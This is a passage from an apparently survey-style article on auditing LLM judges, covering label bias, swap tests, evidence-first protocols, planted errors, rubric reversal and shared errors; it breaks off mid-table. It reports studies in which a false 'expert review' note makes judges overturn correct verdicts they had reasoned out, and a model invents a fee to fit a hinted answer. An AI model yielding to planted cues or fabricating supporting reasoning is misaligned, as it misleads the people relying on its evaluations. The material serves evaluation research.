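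Marioriyad and colleagues cannot show that m, the rate at which rationales mention the label, is exactly zero. When none of 200 rationales mentions a label, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. This makes little difference to a summary. An auditor who suspects that the label affected the verdict could add "Mentions who wrote the answer" to the list of key points by hand, but false matches could then outnumber the few real ones.

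Summaries are more useful as part of a swap test. The auditor puts the technician label on Answer 1 in every pair, summarises the rationales, then moves the label to Answer 2 and summarises again. The answer texts stay the same, so "Answer 1 covers more of the steps" should appear in about the same share of rationales both times. For the judge that always follows the label, that share would fall from 100% to zero. The auditor would learn that the praise depends on the label even though no rationale mentions the label.

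### Placebo labels and locked evidence

Marioriyad and colleagues tested for omissions but did not try to prevent them. *Faithful or Fabricated?*, from May 2026, also tests whether labels influence a judge less if it has to record its evidence before deciding.

The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr. They compared summaries of documents about subjects such as business and science. In early trials they almost always preferred an LLM's summary to one from older software that extracts sentences from the document. The LLM summaries may really have been better, so most of the experiments used equal-content pairs, each made up of two versions of a summary by the same LLM. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 ties and the other 92.

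Each judge saw the pairs under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: one label for text by an LLM and another for text by traditional software, each on the correct summary.
- Flip: the same labels, swapped.
- Placebo: a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- Reveal-after: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the true ones and can revise its verdict.

On equal-content pairs the "true" labels are not really true, since an LLM wrote both summaries. The condition still tests whether labels change verdicts.

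The researchers also compared three protocols. In the baseline, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. The structured protocol has it consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third protocol, called proof-before-preference, locks the evidence:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a score or verdict.
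2. The program locks the notes, and the judge scores both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The scores are added up to give the verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

With the baseline protocol, labels had a large effect on the verdicts. This table gives the number of pairs out of 1,000 in which each judge preferred summary 1, which had the "LLM" label in the truth condition:

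| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The researchers give no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 pairs the sampling error is only about 3 points, too small to explain shifts of 29 to 49 points. The shifts could still depend on the wording of the prompt, which the researchers did not vary, and much larger models may behave differently.

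It is harder to say what the judges were responding to. The paper's main measure starts from the change in verdicts relative to the blind condition:

label anchoring = movement towards the summary that the label favours / all movement

For the baseline protocol this is 1.00 with true labels and about 0 with flipped ones. A judge that favoured the "LLM" label would have switched to summary 2 when the labels were flipped, but every judge chose summary 1 more often than it had without labels. The paper describes this in one place as resistance to misleading labels, but the judges may have preferred the first summary. Their blind verdicts were close to even, though, so such a preference would have to appear only when labels are present.

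The researchers say they randomised the order of the summaries, which would rule out a preference for the first position if the numbers refer to texts rather than positions. A mistake in displaying or recording the flipped labels would also fit the counts. Some of the published figures do conflict, since Mistral's counts imply a 45-point shift under flipped labels but the paper's breakdown lists 25. The experiment shows that adding labels changed many verdicts, but it doesn't establish that the judges favoured text by LLMs.

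The measures of the rationales are weaker. For pairs in which the flipped labels left the verdict unchanged, the researchers compared the embeddings of the blind and labelled explanations:

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 implies a similarity of −0.50 to −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be clearly similar, so the researchers probably used a different formula from the one they printed. In their tests of writing style, the same measure stayed below 0.3.

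They also checked whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the label's favoured side or of the other side. Mistral had the highest share on the favoured side, at about 43%, so most explanations were closer to the other side even for the most affected judge. Without the same score for blind explanations, we can't tell whether the labels changed what the judges wrote.

### Does recording the evidence first help?

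Locking the evidence made the verdicts far more stable. Under this protocol the judges declared ties on 82% to 94% of pairs, and that range barely changed when labels appeared. The structured protocol also produced many ties in the blind condition (71% to 84%), but true labels reduced them to between 8% and 22%. Having the judge consider each criterion therefore gave little protection against the labels.

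The tests of writing style gave a similar result. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text, or made its tone more confident without changing the facts. Judges that locked their evidence were the least affected, and the structured protocol did worse than the baseline. The researchers suggest that criteria such as fluency give a judge a reason to reward an assertive tone.

The results for revised verdicts look even stronger. After seeing the true labels, judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the baseline protocol and 76% to 82% under the structured one, but only 5% to 22% when they had locked their evidence.

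These revisions may have little to do with the labels. Under the baseline protocol, Mistral chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs, whether the labels it saw at the start were flipped or true. But when it saw the true labels after giving its verdict, it abandoned summary 1 in 76% of cases. If the figures come from the same pairs, the true labels cannot have favoured the new verdicts. Mistral may have changed its answer because the follow-up prompt implied that something was wrong. Asking it to reconsider without revealing any labels would test this.

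A judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on all the paper's measures of verdict stability. Those ties would be correct for pairs with equal content, but a useful judge must also recognise when one summary is better. The next experiment should use pairs in which experts agree on the better summary, and measure how often a judge that has locked its evidence chooses that summary.

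*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for more capable judges, which evaluate the work of AI agents and can run code, query databases and inspect files. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS 120B, and automated checks supplied the correct verdicts. Each judge evaluated each item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a false note in the prompt claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

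The note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, a judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of a database as required, but still failed it because of the note. Even a casual remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned about 10%.

Three LLM classifiers, one of them also Opus 4.7, categorised the judges' errors. For Sonnet and Opus, 67% and 75% of the harmful changes were cases of "over-trust", in which the judge investigated properly, reached the correct conclusion in writing, and then reversed it to agree with the note. A reader of the full record could catch this contradiction, but a short key point based on the final verdict could easily omit it. In other cases the judge invented evidence or stopped investigating too early, and the two smaller judges made these mistakes more often.

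Brown and colleagues also tested requiring Sonnet to work out the task's requirements, cite something it had observed for each, and pass the work only if all of them had support. This lowered the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews lowered it to 5%, although the researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of cue the judge would face. The 5% gives a rough upper limit for ordinary variation between runs, which the main comparison did not measure separately.

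The two studies differ in too many ways to show why the evidence requirement worked in one and hardly helped in the other. The small judges compared near-identical summaries and could declare a tie, while Sonnet had to pass or fail work for which one verdict was correct. Sonnet's checklist required evidence for a pass but not for a fail, so it did little to protect against a note claiming failure. A separate check that overturned any fail without a specific observed fault also left the rate at 16%. Many of the wrong verdicts probably came with a specific complaint, which a rationale summary would count like any other fault.

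### When the reasoning is consistent but biased

If a judge writes one conclusion and returns another, an auditor can spot the conflict without knowing the right answer. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested how far this kind of check can go by having an LLM auditor, which wasn't given the correct answers, examine whether other models' reasoning supported their answers. Those models were solving problems rather than judging texts, and most were from 2024 or earlier.

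The researchers added a confident but wrong hint to school maths problems. In one case, Llama 3.3 worked out that 20 + 25 = 45, then answered 50 "to align with your suggestion". It corrected itself after the auditor pointed out the contradiction. Across the models, wrong hints lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points, and a firmly worded audit recovered 2.6 to 6.4 points.

Checking whether the steps lead to the answer can fail when the model changes its reasoning to fit the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that the fees on a house exceeded a buyer's budget by $9,500. A politely worded audit then mentioned the hint of $11,403 and suggested a missing setup fee, and Claude invented such a fee to reach the hinted figure. A reader who made only this check would find less wrong with the new rationale than with Llama's contradiction, although Claude's new answer was false.

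Chang and Geng also used 1,000 problems about cause and effect and found 51 that no model fixed under any version of the audit. They describe these as cases of well-structured reasoning with a biased conclusion. In several, a model cited historical trends as evidence that a policy worked, though the trends showed only that two things occurred together.

Their catalogue of the 51 cases is more mixed than this description suggests. Eight contain no reasoning for an auditor to check, and at least two have a correct verdict with an incomplete diagnosis. That leaves at most 41 cases of consistent but biased reasoning. A rationale summary still cannot detect such cases. If a judge makes the same bad argument 500 times, the software will produce a clear key point with a high count and few matching errors.

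### Should plausible rationales count as explanations?

Wang would claim no more for a model than its evidence supports. This standard is meant for accounts of human choices, but it also applies to LLM judges. Before calling an account an explanation, a researcher should specify what it is meant to explain, rule out weaker alternatives, use evidence suited to the claim, and limit the conclusion to the setting tested.

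A judge's rationale may be only a plausible reason made up to fit the verdict. An auditor can test for this by giving another LLM the same answers and the judge's scores, and having it write the rationales. If summarising these rationales gives the same key points with similar counts, the original summary contains nothing specific to the judge. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better than other models' explanations did, which is evidence against the most sceptical view, that rationales contain nothing specific to the model that wrote them.

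Wang also discusses people with a looser standard, who count anything that helps a user understand a decision or act on it as an explanation. This standard is reasonable for a developer repairing a chatbot, who can use a true complaint about a missing step even if the judge lowered the score for another reason. It is not enough for an auditor, who needs to know the reason for the score. Others point out that people also give mistaken accounts of their own decisions. Wang replies that this is why psychologists treat such accounts as data to be checked.

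Wang accepts that rationales can suggest hypotheses, which may be their best use for an auditor. If "Leaves out a necessary step" is the most common key point, the auditor can take 50 answers with that complaint and make two edited versions of each, one with the missing step added and one with an unnecessary sentence of the same length. The judge then scores both versions. If scores rise only when the missing step is added, the key point describes something that affects the judge's scores. The test takes 100 new judgements, plus the work of editing the answers.

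A summary of rationales can only suggest hypotheses about factors that the rationales mention. To find others, the auditor should check the judge's prompt for anything besides the rubric and the texts, such as a model's name, a date or an earlier reviewer's note, and run a swap test on each.

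## Judges compared with known answers and human graders

A swap test can show that a label or a note influenced a judge's verdicts. But a judge that passes every such test could still misapply its rubric by misreading a criterion the same way every time.

To check whether a judge's verdicts are correct, an auditor has to compare them with reference labels, which come either from errors planted in the texts or from human graders. Rereading the rationales isn't enough, because "Covers every step the customer needs" reads the same whether it is true or false.

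### Errors planted in answers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted errors in answers to 2,092 questions on medicine, law, maths, science, logic and general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a flawed counterpart to the correct answer, with one error of a set type:

- an invented fact, such as a made-up statistic
- a reversed logical relation, such as cause and effect swapped
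- an overclaim, which turns a qualified statement into an absolute one
- an omission of an essential condition, such as when a treatment is unsafe

Seven judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, picked the better one and explained their choice in two to four sentences. The researchers knew which answer contained the error, so they could mark every verdict without consulting an expert.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the rationales for 100 correct verdicts from each judge. For each one, Claude saw both answers and the type of planted error, and it accepted the rationale only if the judge had pointed out that specific error. General praise for the better answer or a complaint about something else didn't count. Claude accepted 622 of the 700 rationales (89%), so in about one case in nine the judge picked the right answer without naming what was wrong with the other one.

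A human reviewer checked all 78 rejected rationales and thought that 10 of them should have passed. The reviewer also checked 42 of the accepted rationales and agreed with Claude every time. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. But finding no mistakes in 42 cases is still compatible with a mistake rate of up to 7% among the accepted rationales, so the true share of rationales that should pass could be from about 84% to 90%. The reviewer could also see Claude's decisions, which makes agreement more likely.

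The gap between verdicts and rationales looks larger on a subset of 245 questions that at least one judge got wrong. GPT-4o-mini named the error in 75% of the rationales checked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 86%. But GPT-4o-mini picked the right answer for only 27% of the questions, so it gave the right verdict for the right reason in about 20% of cases (0.27 × 0.75), compared with 77% for Claude. These figures need caution because the rationale percentages and their margins of error are consistent with samples of just four rationales for GPT-4o-mini and seven for Claude. GPT-4o-mini also did worse than guessing partly because the researchers built the subset from the judges' mistakes.

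Nobody checked the rationales for wrong verdicts. Those rationales might have cited the invented fact as a strength, or they might have named the error even though the judge picked the flawed answer. Suppose a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and its rationales name the error in 89% of those. Then 712 rationales name the error, 88 defend the right answer without naming the error, and 200 are unchecked. A summary would draw its key points from all 1,000 rationales.

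### Right about omissions, perhaps for the wrong reason

Judges with high overall accuracy were not the best at spotting omissions. The last column of this table is the share of questions that a judge got right both with the original flawed answer and with a version padded to about twice the length:

| Judge | Invented facts | Omissions | Right with and without padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 86% | 93% |
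| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 94% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 95% | 51% |

Li and colleagues treat the middle column as a measure of sensitivity to omissions, but they don't test whether the judges are responding to length instead. Deleting a condition probably makes an answer a little shorter, so a judge that favours longer answers would pick the complete one without detecting the omission. The three judges that padding misled most often are also among the best on omissions, as we would expect if length influenced their choices.

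The rationales could help decide between the two explanations, because a judge that noticed the omission should be able to identify what was missing. The paper doesn't break down its rationale results by error type, but omissions and overclaims make up 79 of the 120 rationales that the human reviewer read. That sample includes every rejected rationale, plus accepted ones spread across the four error types. Judges therefore probably failed most often to identify omissions and overclaims after choosing the right answer.

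The researchers also report results for 139 harder pairs, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro added a small flaw to the correct answer and true statements to the flawed one. Five of the seven judges chose correctly on less than 40% of the omission pairs, though there were only 30 of these. A judge could easily call the answer with the added statements "more complete", which would then appear in a summary as a strength, even though the answer lacks an essential condition. GPT-4o-mini was second best on the omission pairs with 52%, but it may have been guessing, since its accuracy on all the harder pairs was 51%.

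An auditor can use planted errors to test the judge and the summary together. Suppose she deletes the power warning from 200 washing-machine answers and mixes them into a run of 2,000. If the judge notices 70% of the deletions, names 89% of those in its rationales, and the matcher finds 85% of the rationales that do so, the summary will include

200 × 0.70 × 0.89 × 0.85 ≈ 106

of the 200 under "Omits a safety warning". The auditor learns that the line misses nearly half of such cases, and she can look at each step to see where they went missing.

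However, the result depends on the source of the planted errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers for 200 of the questions, the judges' accuracy fell by an average of 18 points, and by as much as 40 for invented facts. GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as about equally subtle. An auditor should therefore plant errors that resemble the chatbot's real ones and not treat the detection rate as a fixed property of the judge.

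### Checking one stated requirement at a time

Li and colleagues gave the judges only a general preference for accurate, complete and reliable answers as a rubric. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can apply a specific written criterion. The judges evaluated the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Some agents had written research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Others had worked on software and left records averaging 49,400 tokens.

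The dataset has 2,458 items, each with one piece of work, one criterion and a human label for whether the work meets it. Two groups labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then rechecked the evidence to settle the disagreements. They had already removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, about 6% of the original pool, so the results don't cover such criteria.

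The 18 judges answered yes or no with a short justification. For each category of criteria, the researchers calculated

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria judged met + share of unmet criteria judged unmet)

and averaged the results. Ordinary accuracy would reward a judge that always said "met", since the work met 698 of the 843 software criteria. Such a judge would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

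Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on software work, with 89.4%. Most other judges scored between 88% and 92% on reports and between 70% and 87% on software. The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as a typical group of annotators, even though the final labels came partly from those same annotators.

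An error rate of about 10% can distort a list of complaints. If GPT-5.4 were equally likely to make a mistake on met and unmet criteria, it would correctly fail 130 of the 145 unmet software criteria and wrongly fail 74 of the 698 met ones. A summary of its rationales would report 204 failures (24% of the criteria) instead of the true 145 (17%), and more than a third of the complaints would be false.

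Peng and colleagues compared the judges' justifications with human reasons and found two main types of failure. In what they call partial satisfaction, the judge overlooks part of the criterion. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that listed the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. In requirement expansion, the judge adds a condition that the criterion doesn't contain. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. The paper doesn't report how often each type occurred.

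Repeating the judgement doesn't fix these failures if the judge usually misreads the criterion. If a single call is right 30% of the time, a majority of three calls is right 22% of the time, and a majority of nine only 10%. In the researchers' tests, voting improved most judges by a few points, but GPT-OSS-120B did worse on software with nine votes than with one.

### An English answer that should have been Chinese

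One of the software tasks required all user-facing text to be in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, but the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, marked the requirement as met because the user's prompt was in English. Replying in the user's language is usually good practice, but here the judge substituted that unstated requirement for the stated one.

Suppose 1,000 tasks have this rule and the agent writes in English in 300 of them. The judge passes all 300, with rationales such as "Communicates clearly in the user's language". A summary that includes praise could then list "Responds in the user's language: 300 tasks (30%)" as a strength.

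The line in the summary is a count of 300 violations, but most ways of checking the summary would find nothing wrong. The agent did respond in the user's language, so the praise is accurate, and the matches and the count are right. The rationales may even be faithful, if the judge passed the work because the languages matched.

An auditor who compares the list with the rubric might notice that the rule specifies Chinese. She could not if the software had merged the line into "Follows language instructions", which sounds like a restatement of the rule. CLEAR would probably omit the line, because the judge passed these outputs. Either way, the summary would not report the violations as a fault. A simple language-detection program could find all 300 violations, because it checks the outputs instead of what the judge wrote about them.

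### Disagreements between a judge and expert graders

Most criteria are harder to check than which language a text is in. For partial credit in a maths exam, the best available reference is an expert's grade. *RealMath-Eval* collected 224 answers by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, and experts graded them step by step against a rubric. When a second grader independently marked 50 of the answers, the two scores were identical for 82% of them and always differed by less than two points.

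The four LLM judges did much worse. Their scores matched the experts' for only 26% to 38% of the answers and were off by at least two points for 26% to 49%. Instructing Gemini 3 Pro to verify the student's work before scoring it raised the share of these large errors from 29% to 35%. This instruction is similar to the evidence-first judging in *Faithful or Fabricated?*.

The researchers then used Gemini's rationales to investigate the 64 answers on which its score differed from the expert's by at least two points. An LLM read the problem, the rubric, the student's answer, both scores and Gemini's explanation, and assigned each disagreement to a category. Experts corrected its choices. The results were:

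| Category | What the judge and the expert disagreed about | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Error severity | How much a calculation or copying mistake should cost | 26 |
| Process norms | Skipped steps, undefined variables or unusual formatting | 18 |
| Logical rigour | Gaps in an argument, such as a missing case | 20 |
| Insight recognition | A valid method that the rubric doesn't mention | 0 |

Reading rationales alongside expert grades is more useful than summarising them alone, because the expert grades show which rationales to examine. In one case, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini identified this as a major error in its rationale but still gave 11 points out of 14, because the later steps made sense for the wrong function. The expert gave 2. In another case, Gemini correctly identified a proof as incomplete but deducted only one point for it, and gave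 a total of 10 where the expert gave 5.

A summary would record both complaints accurately, under key points such as "Error in simplifying the expression" and "Incomplete proof". Gemini found the faults but gave them too little weight, and a key point doesn't contain the weight. An auditor with expert grades for a sample could add it by calculating, for each key point,

average overscoring = mean of (judge's score − expert's score) over the answers matched to it

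If the average is 3 points for "Early error, but the later steps are consistent" and close to zero for the other key points, she knows where the judge departs from the rubric. She will need enough graded answers for each key point, since she could learn little from an average of three or four cases.

The four categories cover some kinds of disagreement better than others. In the instructions to the LLM that sorted the cases, the definitions of the first three all describe a strict expert and a lenient judge, so a case where the judge was too harsh about a small slip would not have fitted any of them properly. Insight recognition may have had no cases because it was mainly for valid methods that the human grader had missed, and the researchers corrected unreasonable human grades during the same review.

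Some of the 18 disagreements about process norms may come from the judge's prompt, which ended by reminding the judge to focus on mathematical understanding rather than formatting, and to give credit for correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better. The experts took off points when students skipped steps, so a judge that follows its prompt will disagree with them. Rewriting the prompt might work better than replacing the judge.

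*RealMath-Eval* also had language models write 224 solutions to the same problems, which experts graded in the same way. Gemini's scores matched the experts' on 68% of these solutions and 38% of the students' answers. Tests made from LLM-written answers, including most tests with planted errors, may therefore overstate how well a judge will grade people's work.

### Errors that different judges share

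Comparing two judges' key points avoids the expense of expert grades, but agreement makes a complaint more credible only if the judges tend to make different mistakes. Otherwise, both lists may contain "Weak grammar" with similar counts because the judges share the same error.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models and found many shared mistakes. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The main comparison was between a decision model called Jev and three inexpensive LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four applied the same written criteria to texts that people had already rated.

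For seven sets of texts, most criteria had graded levels, such as 1 to 5. This table gives the average agreement on each set, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

| Texts | Between judges | Judges and human labels | Between human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners of English | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
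| Single turns in a dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Replies by AI assistants | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chat replies on set topics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chat replies in a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven sets. That alone doesn't prove that they share errors, because even perfect judges would agree with each other more than with noisy labels, and the last column shows that the raters often disagreed.

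A second analysis deals with part of this problem. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident on each of the seven sets, 84 in all, and checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on the same cases. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. To estimate how many would match anyway, the researchers measured how often each LLM judge gave that wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label. On this basis, they would have expected only 50% to match. The LLM judges also repeated 87% of the most confident errors made by a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, where 48% would have been expected.

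An auditor who had used one of these LLM judges to check Jev would have exposed about 4% of those errors. The percentages apply only to the most confident errors. For all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges exceeded the expected rate by 9 to 34 percentage points, depending on the set. The study also compares only verdicts, but two LLM judges could reach the same wrong verdict for different reasons. Their key points might then differ and give the auditor a clue.

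Peng and colleagues seem to contradict this finding. They report that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on software work, and conclude that strong judges are not interchangeable. They don't define overlap. If it means the shared errors divided by all the items that either judge got wrong, and both judges make equally many errors, then

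share of one judge's errors that the other repeats = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap)

This gives 28% for reports and 34% for software. If the judges' errors were independent, these shares would be close to their error rates, roughly 7% and 13%. So these judges also shared more errors than chance would produce, though some of the excess is expected because some items are harder for every judge.

The difference from Jev's confident errors is still large. In Peng and colleagues' data, a second judge would have disagreed with about two-thirds or more of the first judge's errors. Their criteria were yes-or-no questions that annotators could settle from the evidence, while most of Rao and Callison-Burch's required the judge to choose a level on a scale. Cross-checking is probably more useful for questions like "Does the answer mention switching off the power?" than for ones like "How good is the grammar,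 from 1 to 5?"

### Why the judges might fall short together

The judges may share errors because the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. The raters had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read versions the researchers had written. On the essays, 36% of the human ratings were at level 4 or 5, compared with at most 4% for Jev and the three LLM judges. The raters may have treated level 5 as "excellent for a learner", and the judges as "flawless". If so, the judges scored low because they followed a rubric that left out the raters' convention.

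This explanation does not easily account for the Decider's result. The Decider read the same texts as the other judges, but one version gave the human label for 51.0% of the essay ratings, almost the same as the 51.4% for human raters. The Decider may have learned similar conventions from human-labelled training data. Rao and Callison-Burch say its result on the essays remains unexplained.

They list other possible causes. All the judges may read criteria too literally, avoid the highest levels, or have absorbed the same habits in training. The Decider's training data, for instance, includes an unknown number of examples labelled by a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna. The labels are also doubtful for many of the confident errors. On the sets with several raters, the raters disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors, so a fair number of these may not be clear errors.

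Human labels can also reflect something other than the criterion. For the AI assistants' replies, human ratings of correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness. A judge that assessed only correctness would seem to make mistakes whenever a reply was correct but unhelpful. An auditor who uses human grades as reference labels should check that the graders assessed what the rubric describes.

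The data can't separate these explanations, but the researchers suggest experiments that might, such as giving the judges' criteria to people who have no rater training and don't know the conventions. If these people also score the essays too low, the written criteria are probably incomplete, and better wording or sample essays for each level should help the judges. If they score the essays as the original raters did, the judges probably share a fault, and adding another judge of the same kind is unlikely to expose it.

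## Experiments that change the rubric

To test whether a judge responds to the rubric itself, a researcher can change the rubric and keep the texts the same. Reference labels and cue experiments don't test this directly. Reference labels are used to measure how often a judge is wrong, and cue experiments test whether something outside the rubric affects its verdicts.

If a judge follows its rubric, its verdicts should change when the rubric's meaning changes, but not when only the form changes. Suppose the washing-machine rubric allows at most 2 for an answer that omits a safety step, and a tester raises the limit to 4. Some answers without the power warning should now score higher, and all other scores should stay the same. Renumbering the levels changes only the form, so an excellent answer should get the top level whether that level is numbered 5 or 1.

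### Turning the scale upside down

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether form matters by reversing the numbers. On a five-point scale, "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", and so on down the scale, while the criteria stayed the same. The researchers then converted the reversed scores back:

restored score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

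On a scale from 1 to 5, the restored score is 6 minus the reversed score. A judge that gives an answer 4 under the normal rubric should give it 2 under the reversed one, which is restored to 6 − 2 = 4. If the judge gives 4 both times, the restored score is 2, so the answer has dropped two levels because of the numbering.

Some scores change between runs even if the prompt stays the same. To separate out this noise, the researchers ran the normal rubric twice and calculated

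deficit = share of equal scores in two normal runs − share of equal scores in a normal and a restored run

These are some of the results for SummEval, a set of 1,600 document summaries that people have rated:

| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and restored runs agree | Deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 |
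| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |

Gemma nearly always gives the same scores when the run is repeated, so most of its changes come from the reversal, while most of GPT-5.4's changes are ordinary noise. Without the repeated run, the two models would look equally robust.

The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and zero in the other. It exceeded 2 points, the margin that the researchers treat as practically important, in 30 combinations, and 25 of these also had confidence intervals entirely above zero. Using a larger model did not reliably reduce the deficit, since the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion-parameter one on four of the five benchmarks.

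The data only partly support the objection that a scale on which 1 is best is simply confusing and that the normal scores are fine. GPT-4o mini was nearly as consistent on the reversed scale as on the normal one (87% and 90% agreement between repeated runs, on a subset of SummEval), so random slips explain little of its deficit. On RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers, Gemma was over 2.5 points more accurate with two reversed runs than with two normal ones. On SummEval, however, scores from the normal scale agreed slightly better with people's.

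The deficit is also the same whether a score changes by one level or by four. Gemma had a deficit of 12 points on BiGGen-Bench, which tests a range of abilities, but ranked the tested systems in the same order in both directions. GPT-4o mini's two rankings correlated at only 0.29. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the two directions, which raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. But averaging any two runs reduces noise, and in 20 further comparisons, averaging one run in each direction never clearly beat both the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs.

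Judges in this study wrote their reasoning before the score, but the researchers did not analyse it. An auditor could summarise the rationales from both numbering directions. If "Leaves out a necessary step" is equally common in both but the restored scores differ, the numbering has affected how the judge turns a complaint into a score.

### Changing what the rubric requires

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, varied both the form and the meaning of the rubric. They used 72 reports on security weaknesses in 12 invented cloud-computing systems. They had planted the errors, so they knew which 24 reports were correct. Each rubric was a list of yes/no checks, and a report normally passed only if it passed every check. One of the researchers wrote six checks for each system, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve.

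They also presented each list in three forms. This table gives the share of correct reports that passed, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge:

| Author of the checks | Checklist | One paragraph | Each check scored 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Replacing the judge with a smaller or larger Claude model changed the checklist figures by less than 5 points. The rubric's form had almost no effect, unlike its content, which had a very large one.

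Most of these judges answered yes or no, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the scale-reversal results. When the Claude models used a general scale from 1 to 5 and a report needed a 5 to pass, the share of correct reports they passed varied widely: 12.5% for Haiku, 56.2% for Sonnet and 79.2% for Opus. Numbered levels may be harder to apply consistently than yes/no checks.

The judges followed the machine-written checks, but the checks were wrong for the task. Nearly every check that failed a correct report required something the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. A summary would turn these failures into a key point with a high count, and both the count and the rationales could be accurate. The auditor would then need to correct the rubric rather than the judge.

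When a text must pass every check, small error rates in the individual checks can add up to a large overall error rate. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct texts, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of correct texts will pass.

### Removing a check instead of counting mentions

Asgari and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure how much each check contributes to a text's failure. The method adds the checks to an empty rubric one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each check a value equal to the average change it causes in the result.

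Take a rubric with two checks, P ("tells the customer to switch off the power") and S ("covers every necessary step"), and an answer that fails both:

- If P comes first, adding it changes the verdict from pass to fail, and adding S changes nothing. P gets 1 and S gets 0.
- If S comes first, S gets 1 and P gets 0.

The average is ½ for each check. For an answer that fails only P, adding P changes the verdict in any order, so P gets 1 and S gets 0. In general, each check that a text fails gets 1 divided by the number of checks the text fails.

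Now suppose that the judge fails 15 answers. Four are truly flawed and fail only P. Six are flawed and fail both checks. The other five are correct but fail S, perhaps because the judge demands a step that this machine does not require. If every rationale names each failed check, the results are:

| Check | Rationales that mention it | Credit for flawed answers | Blame for correct answers | Effect of removing the check |
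|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (power) | 10 | 4 + 6 × ½ = 7 | 0 | 4 flawed answers pass |
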